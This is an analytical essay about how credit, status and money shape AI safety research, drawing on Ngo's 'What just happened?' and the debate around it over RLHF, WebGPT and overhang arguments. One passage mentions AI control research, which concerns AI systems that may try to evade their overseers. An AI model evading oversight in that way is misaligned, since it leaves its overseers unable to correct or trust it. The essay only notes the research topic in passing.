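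In ordinary science, other researchers can repeat the work and find mistakes, but the priority rule rewards whoever makes a discovery first, so they gain little by doing so. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings would replicate. Competition for priority can also encourage secrecy and sloppy practice, as Scientific American has noted. Either would make a faulty safety method harder to catch.

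Strevens's condition, that a second success adds little, often doesn't hold in safety work either. Suppose one safeguard stops 90 per cent of dangerous actions and a second, developed later, also stops 90 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, the two together let through 1 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 10. Yet the second safeguard's inventors might get little credit if their colleagues regarded the problem as already solved.

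Selfish researchers may also disregard harm to outsiders. In the worked example, a researcher on A who expects 0.116 units of credit would gain by moving to any project that offered 0.13, even one that also helped someone build a more dangerous system. If she is selfish, she has a reason to care about the harm only if other people notice it and hold it against her, or if she expects to suffer from it herself. The danger to herself could be a strong motive, but her decision may change the overall risk so little that the career benefit matters more to her.

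Science has also had time to correct its mistakes. In 1774, nearly every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance. By 1804, chemists had abandoned it, and the field could tolerate that thirty-year delay. If a company relies on a mistaken safety method when it releases a very powerful system, there may be no second attempt, and no one left to assign blame. Kitcher suggests that scientists might back a minority theory because they want to be remembered as its early champions, but that incentive works only if later generations exist to remember them.

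The danger of an irreversible mistake strengthens Kitcher's case for diversity. With invented figures again, suppose a field is 60 per cent confident in one theory and 40 per cent confident in its rival. If everyone works on the first theory, the field gains 1 if it is true and loses 1 if it is false, for an expected gain of 0.2. If the field divides its effort, it has a 50 per cent chance of settling the question and gaining 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.25, which is slightly better. But if backing the wrong theory leads to a catastrophe, with a loss of 10 instead of 1, the expected result of putting everyone on the first theory falls to −3.4, and dividing is much better. Such a field would benefit from having people on both theories, but the search for credit may not put them there, so funders could pay directly for work on the neglected one.

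### Screening people by motive

In about 2009, a commenter on a rationalist forum went further, proposing that people working on existential risk should tend to keep status seekers out of positions of great responsibility, even if this greatly reduced the number of volunteers. The commenter thought that status seekers probably greatly outnumber true altruists, and tentatively believed that status seekers would do worse work. One reason was the long-term differences in performance that the commenter had seen or heard about in science, programming, management and politics. The other was the psychological finding that people are more reliable when they find the work itself rewarding. The same discussion included the worry that activism about existential risk would become a way to impress prospective friends and lovers.

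The personal observations are hard to assess, since other people can't check the cases or see which ones the commenter forgot. Poor work may also make a person look like a status seeker afterwards. The psychological research gives the proposal some support, particularly the West Point results, but it hardly measured the desire for status.

The proposal is compatible with Kitcher's argument. His credit seekers are useful because many of them compete and none can decide what the others work on. The head of an organisation or a grant programme can make that decision for dozens of people, and competitors may do little to correct it. A field could therefore welcome ambitious researchers but be more careful about whom it puts in charge. Bright's model suggests a different danger in putting altruists in charge, because influence makes a noble lie tempting, so the field would still need someone to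 check what they said.

Detecting a motive is harder than deciding what to do about it. Bright points out that a scientist who spreads her favourite theory usually advances her career as well, so observers find it hard to separate her wish to promote the theory from her wish for reward. Asking applicants about their motives helps little, since a status seeker may hide hers or not know it. If an applicant has mixed motives, an interviewer would also have to decide how much ambition is too much.

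A last invented example shows the possible drawbacks of screening. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants mainly want status and 40 are mainly concerned about the risk. Interviewers reject 70 per cent of the status seekers, but they also mistakenly reject 30 per cent of the concerned applicants. They accept 18 status seekers and 28 concerned applicants, which raises the concerned share from 40 to 61 per cent. Now suppose that applicants learn what the interviewers like to hear, and the interviewers reject only 40 per cent of the status seekers. They then accept 36 status seekers and the same 28 concerned applicants. The concerned share falls to 44 per cent, only slightly above the 40 per cent expected without screening, and the interviewers still reject 12 concerned applicants.

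Employers would do better to look at what applicants did when the most useful work was not the work that would earn them the most credit. They could ask whether someone has published a failed experiment, repeated another team's study or handed a promising project to a colleague who was better placed to finish it. Applicants can exaggerate, but former colleagues can often confirm what they did. The test would miss people who never had the chance to make such a choice, especially newcomers. But imitation is less of a problem than in an interview about motives, because an ambitious researcher who repeats someone else's study just to pass has still done useful work.

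## How status and money steer the choice of work

Colleagues and funders can rarely see how much a piece of work lowers the risk from AI, so they reward more visible things, such as papers, working code, popular posts and jobs at famous companies. A researcher who needs a job or a grant therefore has a reason to pick a problem that will give her something to show by the deadline, even if she values status only as a way of staying in the field. As a result, fewer people take on problems that may yield nothing for years. Hardly anyone is praised for withholding a dangerous idea, either.

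### How newcomers choose a topic

*We can all be high status*, a first-person post from the rationalist community, describes the strain of hoping that the community's leading figures will one day listen. The writer does volunteer tasks for effective altruists, wonders whether better marks on a master's degree would lead to invitations, considers writing posts to get upvotes, and resolves to do all of it at once. The writer values each activity for the people it might impress, and could do them all without choosing a problem to solve.

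Newcomers may copy their choice of problem from someone they admire. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI capabilities while describing their work as safety. One commenter on the essay discusses AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to evade their overseers. The commenter says that Redwood Research took up control because of its own strengths and the state of the field, and that junior researchers then copied the topic without fully understanding those reasons. In the commenter's view, many of them more or less wasted their time.

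The commenter puts part of the blame on small grants and training programmes that lead people to start building experiments on about their third day. Those people might have done better to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts and writing down their thoughts, then two weeks proposing experiments for AI companies to run. But newcomers may fear that a mentor would think less of them for asking for six weeks to work out why people were studying the subject. The commenter suspects mentors would take the request better than newcomers expect.

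If this account is right, newcomers believe that approval and the next grant depend on having an experiment under way, so they pick a topic on which admired people have already shown how to run one, without first deciding whether the experiment is worth running. The commenter thinks others copy the most admired researchers because those researchers would rather do research than tell people what to work on, not because of a love of prestige. The commenter raises the possibility of merging about a dozen organisations under a boss who decides what everyone works on, without endorsing it. That would reduce the copying, but the boss's mistakes would affect everyone.

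### Results that others can check

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes the basic research as slow and uncertain, with benefits nobody can specify in advance, which makes it hard to win support for when people think time is short. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the tools but judging them by measurable progress on safety-related tasks. The essay acknowledges the proposal's real appeal but calls it "quietly broken". For instance, a method could raise the score on such a task without explaining why the model behaves as it does.

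The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise increasingly capable AI systems, defended checkable results in a reply to Ngo, arguing that practical applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones and that people who rely on argument alone are likely to fall for intellectual fads. Trying simple methods first also helps researchers avoid illusory insights. For example, researchers might train an AI system by having two copies debate in front of a human judge, and find that the system improves. Unless they have also tried plain human feedback, they can't tell whether the debate helped or the judge's ratings alone caused the improvement.

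This defence is persuasive because work that nobody can check may also bring status. For example, a theorist can gain a reputation for depth, and her admirers may never find out whether she deserves it.

Another participant in the discussion argued that companies would solve the problems customers and managers notice anyway, because their products depend on it. Safety researchers who solve those problems a little earlier may therefore add less than they think. By this argument, researchers should ask whether anyone else has a commercial reason to do the work. For example, customers are more likely to complain that a chatbot refuses a harmless request than that nobody knows how the same training would affect a much more capable system.

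### The ideas that a Prague group kept to itself

In his reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague described work the group left undone. At a retreat in early 2023, ACS discussed how language models were held back by having nowhere to write out their thoughts, as people do on paper, and how to make them better at carrying out tasks by themselves. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable. ACS wrote nothing about them and continued working on its theory of agents made up of other agents.

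Kulveit complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". If ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, from 2023 to 2025, it had trouble raising money and keeping people. Its funding has increased since 2026, and he says it is now growing reasonably fast.

His account is first-hand, but it can't show that restraint caused the trouble. Donors may have doubted the value of such abstract research. ACS also did receive some funding, about $2 million in total according to another commenter. Ideas that seemed obvious at one retreat had probably occurred to people elsewhere, so the silence may have done little to slow AI down, and even a donor who knew the whole story might reasonably have paid very little for that silence.

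The replies do support his point about credit, though, since two commenters praised ACS for things it had done. The one who gave the $2 million figure offered it a small personal donation and mentioned enjoying its conference on the world after advanced AI. The other praised its research.

Ngo gives other examples of restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made secrecy the default for its research because publication might speed up advances in AI capabilities. The researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became mainstream. Ngo understands that she avoided spreading it for the same reason. He finds it notable that the people who make such sacrifices are outsiders with few resources. Kulveit's story suggests that restraint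 may also be a cause of their having few resources, since people who withhold their best ideas have less to show to funders.

Ngo praises Anthropic for its restraint in not releasing its chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic's chief executive has discussed the decision in an interview. But one commenter wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake in the story, and another wished Anthropic had released first, so that it would have won the many users who never try a second chatbot. A small group that holds back an idea has much less to show for its restraint than a famous company that holds back a product.

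### Whether colleagues can reward restraint

Ngo replied to Kulveit that small communities can learn to give this kind of credit, for example by noticing who turns down a job offer. He expects such communities to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small and exclude people who can't sustain the sacrifices. He adds that a few leaders who behave well would make it easier for others to do the same, and that the early rationalists were also few but gained influence quickly.

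Kulveit had already raised a problem with choosing such leaders. People admire Daniel Kokotajlo because he joined OpenAI, left on principle and used the attention to warn the public. Someone with even better foresight would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of them. Ngo largely agrees. He names the writer Ben Hoffman as roughly such a person and says the wider community has paid him little attention, although many of the people Ngo most respects have noticed him.

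Ngo thinks he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because his team had dissolved and he would have had less research freedom if he had stayed. He would like more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige to fall back on. He also concedes that readers should be more sceptical of his advice because he gives it from a position that OpenAI helped him reach.

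A commenter who liked the idea of rewarding restraint noted the practical problem that "anyone can claim to have not done stuff". Rewards could therefore make such claims much harder to believe. Suppose 10 of 100 research groups have withheld an important idea and the other 90 had none to withhold. If restraint earns nothing, perhaps only 2 of the 90 would falsely claim it, and 10 of the 12 claims would be true. If funders paid for restraint and 40 of the 90 claimed it, only 10 of the 50 claims would be true.

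One proposed solution is for a researcher to write down her idea, keep the text secret, and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the text. If other people later discover the idea, she can release the text, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that she wrote it earlier. One commenter considered doing this but decided it wasn't worth the effort. To prove that she had a good version of the idea, a researcher would need to write a lot and perhaps run experiments for a project she had decided to abandon. Another added that having an idea is usually a small part of the difficulty of making it work.

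Hashes would also be easy to abuse. A group could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the three guesses that came true, so readers would have to count the hashes left unexplained. A job offer is easier to verify because the company can confirm it. But if people got credit for turning offers down, some would apply for jobs they never meant to take, and researchers without offers would still get no credit.

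Blaming people for harm might be more practical than rewarding them for restraint, because harmful work leaves evidence. The commenter who raised the problem of false claims compared this to a pollution tax and hoped that someone would quantify the damage. In an interview listed by Bloggingheads.tv (2026), Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, argues for the blunter approach of naming and shaming people who fuel an AI race whose dangers they understand.

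People would still have to agree on what counts as harm. Anthropic's oversight leader accepts that alignment research has made AI more profitable and so sped up its development, but is not convinced that it has made the world worse overall. Someone would also have to be willing to assign blame. Ngo found that he had once strongly downvoted a post that criticized the field's relations with AI companies, probably because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI.

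### An alarm against status

A commenter called John thought Kulveit's complaint missed the point. John says he could very likely earn ten times his current income in a capabilities job, but he would much rather not die. He argues that anyone who keeps the danger in mind should see that taking a few million dollars to bring it closer is a bad deal, and that trouble with funding is well worth putting up with to avoid doing so.

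Kulveit answered that he, John and a few dozen people he knows can reason like this fairly sensibly, but that most people can't sustain it healthily. Their beliefs tend to shift until the rewarding choice also looks harmless. Those who resist this often do so by letting fear of catastrophe override everything else they want, which he considers unhealthy and a poor state of mind for conceptual research. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to sacrifice themselves.

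John has instead trained himself to notice whenever he is drawn to mainstream status, prestige or power, and to react with an inner shout of "IT'S A TRAP!" He believes these rewards usually disappoint people even on their own terms, because pursuing prestige mostly teaches people to conform, and those who gain power by conforming can lead the crowd only where it already wants to go. He thinks others could learn this reaction in principle, but in practice they seem to need a few bad experiences first. A commenter objected that the trap does at least pay "bucketloads of money", which can make everyday life much nicer.

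Another weakness of the alarm is that it responds to mainstream status, while in a small group that admires people who refuse company jobs, refusing one also earns esteem. A co-leader of PauseAI Germany, who had given up a job and had hardly any money left, noticed while writing a comment in the discussion that it was partly a way to say how great they were and to hint that readers might send money. Another participant told Ngo that criticizing the field had probably brought him more respect than his job at OpenAI had.

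Distrusting every form of esteem would lead a researcher to make different mistakes. Some prestigious jobs are useful, and if she automatically refused them, her choices would depend on status just as much as if she always accepted. Suspecting that status has influenced a decision is a better reason to reconsider it than to reverse it.

### Which circle's opinion counts

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, says in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026) that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggests a timid pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution, while founders gain admiration by promising to automate all human labour. Sun thinks this keeps impressionable young people out of safety work, and that the loss is serious because so few people have the necessary talent.

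She thinks technical safety research is better protected from the stigma than policy or journalism, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. People in policy and journalism also get less pay and support to make up for the insult. If she is right, the stigma affects both the size of the field and the balance of work within it. Her conclusions come from interviews and parties rather than a count of career choices, so they can't show how many people the label has put off.

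Circles differ in what they admire. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one participant complained that early employees of AI companies get more respect and speaking invitations than theorists such as Scott Garrabrant. Someone who organises private events replied that in their circle a company job, especially in capabilities, badly damages a person's reputation, while Garrabrant is very welcome. A third person thought both were right about different parts of the community. Several well-known writers on AI risk have never worked for the companies, so theorists may get less recognition partly because fewer people can follow technical theory than can follow these writers' arguments.

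The same job can therefore raise a person's standing in one circle and lower it in another. If one graduate's friends admire the companies and another's despise them, both graduates may follow status and still make opposite choices about working there.

Employers also try to guess what other people will admire. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that Resolution, a research organisation, withdrew a job offer it had made him. By his account, one person there was excited about hiring academics who were new to alignment and worried that Ngo's controversial tweets might put them off. Ngo did not get the impression that any particular academic had objected. If his account is accurate, a guess about what future colleagues would think affected who got the job.

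### What money changes

If John's estimate is right, he gives up nine-tenths of what he could earn. He is guessing about his own prospects, and people with less sought-after skills may face a much smaller gap. But with a gap as large as his, even concern for others can seem to favour the capabilities job. Ignoring tax, someone earning ten times as much could live on their old income and pay nine colleagues to do safety research. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how much harm the capabilities work did, which is hard to estimate, and the person taking the job would be tempted to underestimate it.

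Believing that AI will progress rapidly can make money more attractive. Sun told Qureshi that some researchers expect huge disruption and want to secure a stake in the future for themselves and their families before a "permanent underclass" forms. Someone who thinks AI will soon replace most jobs has more reason to want shares in an AI company than someone who expects little to change. People who worry about AI risk could be motivated in the same way, unless they think the danger is so great that savings will be useless.

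Money often comes with other rewards, so its separate effect is hard to see. Ngo writes that important-looking positions tend to bring money, prestige and closeness to power, and that this was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He doesn't say how much the salary alone mattered. A better test would look at people offered similar work by both a company and a nonprofit, and compare their choices across different pay gaps.

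Donors' money also shapes nonprofits' work. Sun expects people who become rich when AI companies go public to give billions to philanthropy, and she says donors already want to spend more than credible organisations can absorb. This money could help groups like ACS survive without regularly producing impressive results. But many of the new donors will have worked at AI companies, and they may prefer the kinds of research they know from there.

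In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worries that once people have built careers on a particular approach, their livelihoods and status may come to depend on having a solution. This would make it harder to agree later that the world should pause AI development. A generous grant for a promising method could have this effect even if none of its recipients were greedy to begin with.

### Who comes and how people change

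Status and money can alter a workforce by changing who joins (selection) or by changing people after they join (influence). It is hard to distinguish the two with a single survey. Suppose that 100 researchers finish a training programme, and half of them believe that making AI more capable also helps safety, while the other half are sceptical. In one case, 40 believers and 10 sceptics join AI companies, and nobody changes their mind. In another, 25 from each group join, and 15 of the sceptics become believers within three years. A survey of the 50 who joined, taken after three years, would find 40 believers in both cases.

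The difference would show up among the 50 people who stayed outside. Only 10 of them would be believers after pure selection, compared with 25 after pure influence. The number of believers among all 100 researchers would stay at 50 with selection and rise to 65 with influence. Both processes probably happen together.

Sun describes young people avoiding an unpopular field, which affects who ends up working in it. Ngo recalls something similar at DeepMind in about 2018, when few people there took human-level AI seriously. The team working towards it consisted mostly of engineers because few research scientists wanted to join, and the technical safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background. The stigma seems to have changed the mix of skills on both teams.

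The evidence for influence rests more on personal impressions. Ngo thinks most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at dealing with people whose aims conflicted with their own, though he believes he and Kokotajlo learned from the experience. Another commenter would advise the average participant in MATS, a research training programme, against taking even a governance job at OpenAI, because they might not notice how its incentives were affecting them.

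If selection is the main problem, funders can help by making neglected work respectable and secure enough for good people to choose it. This would do less to help someone whose views are already changing inside a company. She might benefit more from precautions like Carlsmith's, such as being able to afford to leave.

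## The gap between stated theories of change and actual motives

A researcher whose views have shifted while working at a company will usually still have a theory of change, and it may be a good one. But she could have worked it out before she took the job, or come up with it afterwards because she wanted to stay. Her colleagues can't tell which from her explanation, and she may not know herself.

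### Why arguments about impact leave room for wishes

Motivated reasoning rarely feels like wishful thinking. People who want a conclusion still look for reasons to believe it, and often give it up if they can't find a respectable one. But they tend to stop looking once they have an argument they like, and to check unwelcome arguments more closely. This bias can take them further on some subjects than on others, because a false belief is harder to keep when events clearly contradict it, as when a bridge collapses.

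Failures in AI risk work are rarely as obvious as a collapsing bridge. People often justify the work by its marginal impact, which is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened if they hadn't. Nobody ever observes the latter. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this makes rationalisation easy, because there are so many possible futures and alternative pasts that people can concentrate on the ones that suit them.

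Suppose a researcher thinks that joining an AI company would do 10 units of good if she came to influence a crucial safety decision, and 8 units of harm if she only helped the company move faster. If she puts the chance of influence at 30 per cent, she should expect a net loss of 2.6 units and stay away. At 50 per cent, she should expect a net gain of 1 unit and join. She can't gather evidence this year to settle which figure is right, so she can choose the higher one because she wants the job, without noticing that this is her reason.

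Ngo compares people who reason like this to an investor who admits that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. This is possible in principle, but in practice the investor is easily fooled because the outcome depends on what everyone else does. Meanwhile, his money makes the bubble bigger.

Jan Kulveit thinks the shift in beliefs he described, towards whatever choice is rewarding, affects even beliefs that people never put into words. If so, someone who gives a bad argument for taking a lucrative job may not privately hold a more accurate opinion. He adds that high intelligence is "not protective", since clever people just produce cleverer justifications. This is his observation rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for arguments about impact, where a clever person can always think of another scenario. Clever people are also good at finding the holes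 in each other's arguments, but Ngo thinks hardly anyone was willing to point them out, because people feared criticising the powerful and habitually treated every disagreement as an honest mistake.

### Ngo's history of three companies

As Ngo understands it, the field's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He argues that alignment researchers sped up capabilities in the name of safety, and that their arguments were loose enough to justify almost anything they wanted to do. He calls the result pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He isn't confident that faster progress in AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who pessimize can't be trusted with great power, and that neither can a community that fails to hold them to account.

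His first examples come from OpenAI. Around 2018, safety researchers there had several proposals for using AI to help people supervise systems too capable for them to check alone. But the engineering they started with was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done little of this work differently. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed for larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them.

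OpenAI also built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, presenting it as alignment research because a model that can look things up should be more honest. That persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, and as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT later inherited much of the code. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved at the time that Schulman's argument was obviously not a good theory of how the work would help.

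Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the supervision proposals, then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo recalls people arguing that speeding up language models would be good for safety, because they were a safer route to human-level AI than DeepMind's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning. He doubts that they meant it, because people who really feared reinforcement learning would be unlikely to have pioneered RLHF. This inference is weaker than he suggests, because someone could sensibly fear an agent that learned everything by trial and error and still accept some reinforcement learning on top of a language model.

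At Anthropic, Ngo points to the company's first paper. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" explained that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no capable general-purpose AI existed to study. Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing an assistant so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He says he doesn't know which of them sincerely believed they were helping alignment more than capabilities.

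Ngo suggests several motives without claiming to know which applied to whom. People may have needed to feel that they were having an impact, or feared wasting their potential, or wanted the money, prestige and closeness to power that he says largely drew him to OpenAI. He expects that most people who joined before him cared less about prestige but let similar feelings distort their reasoning. His account is good evidence of his own motives, but it only gives us a reason to question other people's.

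One part of Ngo's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by assuming that someone else would release something similar anyway. But the most likely alternative was another company whose researchers also worried about AI risk and made the same assumption. Suppose three such teams together bring chatbots forward by two years, and each believes that the others would have done the same thing two months later. Each team then counts itself responsible for only two months. That adds up to six months, and no team counts itself responsible for the other eighteen.

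### Building now to slow down later

Ngo's harshest criticism is of an argument about overhangs, which are stocks of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could let AI improve very suddenly once somebody used them. Some safety researchers concluded that using these resources up early would be better, because later progress, with more dangerous systems, would then be slower.

Ngo thinks people picked whichever input to AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that a shortage of some other input would limit progress. Paul Christiano, one of the most influential alignment researchers and a colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI, used versions of this argument to defend investing in AI agents and using RLHF. Other people worried about AI safety have worked on getting visas for AI researchers, and some have considered starting a large European AI project. If these efforts together succeed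 in speeding up every input, no shortage will be left to slow progress.

Ngo gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom he heard say in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add to the computing power that the algorithms were supposed to catch up with. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman could instead have changed his mind, but Ngo's criticism of himself would still apply. He says he had flinched away from the possibility that Altman didn't mean what he said, and could hardly have imagined a contradiction this large.

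Several commenters thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. One of them, Lukas, said the claim was that the most dangerous stretch of development would last longer if it began earlier, when there were fewer chips, not that powerful AI would be delayed. Researchers and governments would then have more time to study systems that were nearly dangerous enough to matter.

Some invented figures show what has to be true for this to work. Suppose the dangerous period takes 12 units of research, and the supply of chips determines how many units can be done each year. Without an early push, the period begins in 2033, when the supply allows 12 units a year, and ends in 2034. With an early push, it begins in 2030, when the supply allows only 4 units a year, and ends in 2033. The period ends a year sooner but lasts three years instead of one, which could be worthwhile.

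Suppose the early push also excites investors, who pay for so many chips that supply already allows 12 units a year in 2030. The stretch then lasts one year, ending in 2031, and the world has lost three years without any benefit.

Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that investors did get excited. But one commenter thought that chipmakers were already producing as much as they could with current technology, however much anyone invested. Lukas accepted that attracting investment could undermine the argument and said he hadn't worked through the details.

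Some people have changed their minds about the overhang argument. A commenter who used to find it extremely convincing now thinks recent events count against it, and the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team thinks it looks bad or half-baked in retrospect. This is some evidence that not everyone used the argument only as an excuse, though an excuse is also easier to give up now that the models exist.

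### Other explanations for the same record

Pessimization doesn't require bad motives. In an earlier discussion of Ngo's views, one commenter's starting explanation was that capabilities were simply much easier to advance than alignment. The commenter also thought that drawing attention to powerful AI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it. A field of people with good motives might therefore have produced much the same record.

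People also disagree about what to compare the field's record with, and could do so even if they accepted every event in Ngo's history. One participant took pessimizing a goal to mean making things worse than if the field had never existed, and thought the field had clearly done better than that. Another compared the field with what it could easily have done, such as refusing capabilities work and keeping its researchers out of AI companies. By that standard, the charge looked fairly plausible for alignment.

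Different assumptions could also explain much of the disagreement over strategy. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research themselves will worry less about making those systems more capable. One commenter thought such differences mattered more than motivated reasoning, since alignment is still so poorly understood that people can easily reach opposite strategies without either side being very biased. Bias could still play a part, because people may choose their assumptions for the conclusions they support.

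Ngo revised two of his claims during the discussion. One was his criticism of Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they get bigger. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the project's leader and the paper's senior author, and he withdrew the claim.

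Ngo's other revision came after a commenter reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI risk and a critic of the AI companies, had liked an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky particularly liked that the researchers measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too hard. Ngo called this surprising, and it moved him somewhat towards thinking that the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Approval from a critic with nothing to gain is probably the best evidence available that a project looked sensible on its merits when people chose it.

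### What the head of an Anthropic team replied

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed reply to *What just happened?*. He thinks Ngo is asking researchers to be bad scientists. In his view, alignment researchers will keep running into questions about capabilities, and they won't understand their own subject if they avoid those questions. He also thinks keeping the answers secret slows science down. Because he favours trying simple methods first, he thinks Christiano was right to begin with RLHF. But Christiano could equally have made that choice out of ambition, so the choice alone is very weak evidence of his motive.

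Marks accepts much of the criticism. He says he would have made the same decisions as Christiano, so if those decisions made the world worse, he ought to change what he does. But he wants someone to count the benefits as well as the harms. He points out that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and that they can help with research tasks that nobody knows how to score. He thinks all three could have turned out much worse, and that safety work has helped.

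Ngo answered that the field mostly got lucky, and that he doesn't trust anyone, including himself, to calculate the total harm. His case therefore depends heavily on showing that people were rationalising. Lukas told him he could do that without adding up the harm, but only by showing that their arguments were too poor or inconsistent to be an honest attempt to get things right.

Ngo's main example is an essay in which Christiano looked back on his RLHF work and suggested that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with simpler training. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano didn't mention this. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, thought the comparison probably overstated the small model's advantage because its training had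 fitted it to the raters. Ngo conceded that this could greatly reduce the advantage, but said Christiano should have discussed the result even if he thought it misleading. That is a fair criticism of the essay but weak evidence of Christiano's motives, since people leave things out of essays for many reasons.

Ngo would like the community to treat any appeal to an alternative history that nobody can evaluate as a rationalisation, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. Lukas agreed that rationalisation was probably common, but thought such a strict rule would exclude too many useful strategies and demand too much conformity. It would also give a great deal of influence to whoever judged people's integrity, and those judges would have motives too.

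### The charge of insincerity

Another critic on the same forum finds it hard to trust that people in AI safety care about AI safety. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic began in its name and, in the critic's view, greatly increased the danger. Many safety researchers have worked for these companies and stand to make money from faster progress. Others enjoy machine learning research and conclude that the world needs more of it. The critic guesses that for every organisation that is open about its aims, at least three only pretend to care about existential risk, but gives no count. The critic also complained that people call evidence of rapid AI progress "exciting", but later couldn't find the posts.

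A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that reducing existential risk was a fairly large part of their motivation, though far from all of it. The researcher would be shocked if as many as half of the safety staff they had in mind at AI companies were not highly motivated by it. The researcher said that some of these staff give up credit to do work they think will matter, and that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find it elsewhere. The researcher thought scepticism about senior leaders was more reasonable, because their incentives are messier.

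This testimony comes from an insider with an interest in the answer, but it includes behaviour that other people could check, such as giving up credit. It is also compatible with a less flattering explanation. Another participant accepted that the concern is genuine but argued that companies efficiently lose the people whose concern would get in the way of business. If so, everyone left could be sincere about a theory of change that suits their employer.

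The critic later distinguished three kinds of people. Some pretend to care about the risk. Some do care, but also want other things, such as money, and persuade themselves that what they want will make the world safer. Others care and simply make mistakes. The DeepMind researcher asked about people who honestly weigh the risk against their other values and sometimes accept a little more risk.

The director of Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, might be one of them. He wrote publicly that he supports faster AI development, partly because his friends and family could benefit sooner, and that he sees a 15 per cent chance of AI being bad for humans overall. The statement was unusually frank, but people still disagreed about his motives. One reader took it as a plain rejection of concern about existential risk, while the DeepMind researcher thought such concern was part of why he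 did his work.

One participant saw no need to sort people in this way, because the sensible response is to rely on colleagues a little less whether they are dishonest, incompetent or less worried about the risk. That may be enough for deciding whose judgement to trust, but it doesn't help decide what to do about the problem. Better evidence can correct a mistake, but it will have little effect on someone who is pretending, and someone who is rationalising may just find a new argument.

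People can also sound less worried than they are. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalls that colleagues guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal pressure, and the resistance came from the middle layers of the organisation rather than the top. Outsiders who heard the approved answer could therefore learn very little about what the researcher giving it believed.

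### Whether AI risk is a convenient thing to believe in

Years before these arguments, an anonymous critic of effective altruism pointed out that a movement popular with Silicon Valley professionals had decided that computers were one of humanity's biggest problems, and that its members could help by taking well-paid jobs in Silicon Valley and giving some of the money away. The critic suspected that if a different career had been fashionable, the movement would have been warning about a threat related to that career instead.

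A defender replied that AI risk is about the worst possible excuse for building AI. Someone who enjoys making computers more capable and wants to feel virtuous about it would do better to say that AI will cure diseases than that it might kill everyone, since the obvious conclusion from the second claim is that they should stop. The defender added that many of the best-known people worried about AI risk weren't computer scientists, and quoted a complaint that critics call people who try to reduce the risk ignorant if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are.

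This is a good answer to the claim that people invented the danger to suit their careers, but a weaker one to Ngo's claim, which is about what they did once they believed in the danger. Someone who thinks that AI might kill everyone needs a further argument to justify building it, such as that careful people should build it first or that safety research needs a stronger model. With that argument, she can have both the interesting job and the noble purpose. One reader had already replied to the defender that the field's policies looked like an attempt to make AI work without backfiring, rather than to reduce the risk.

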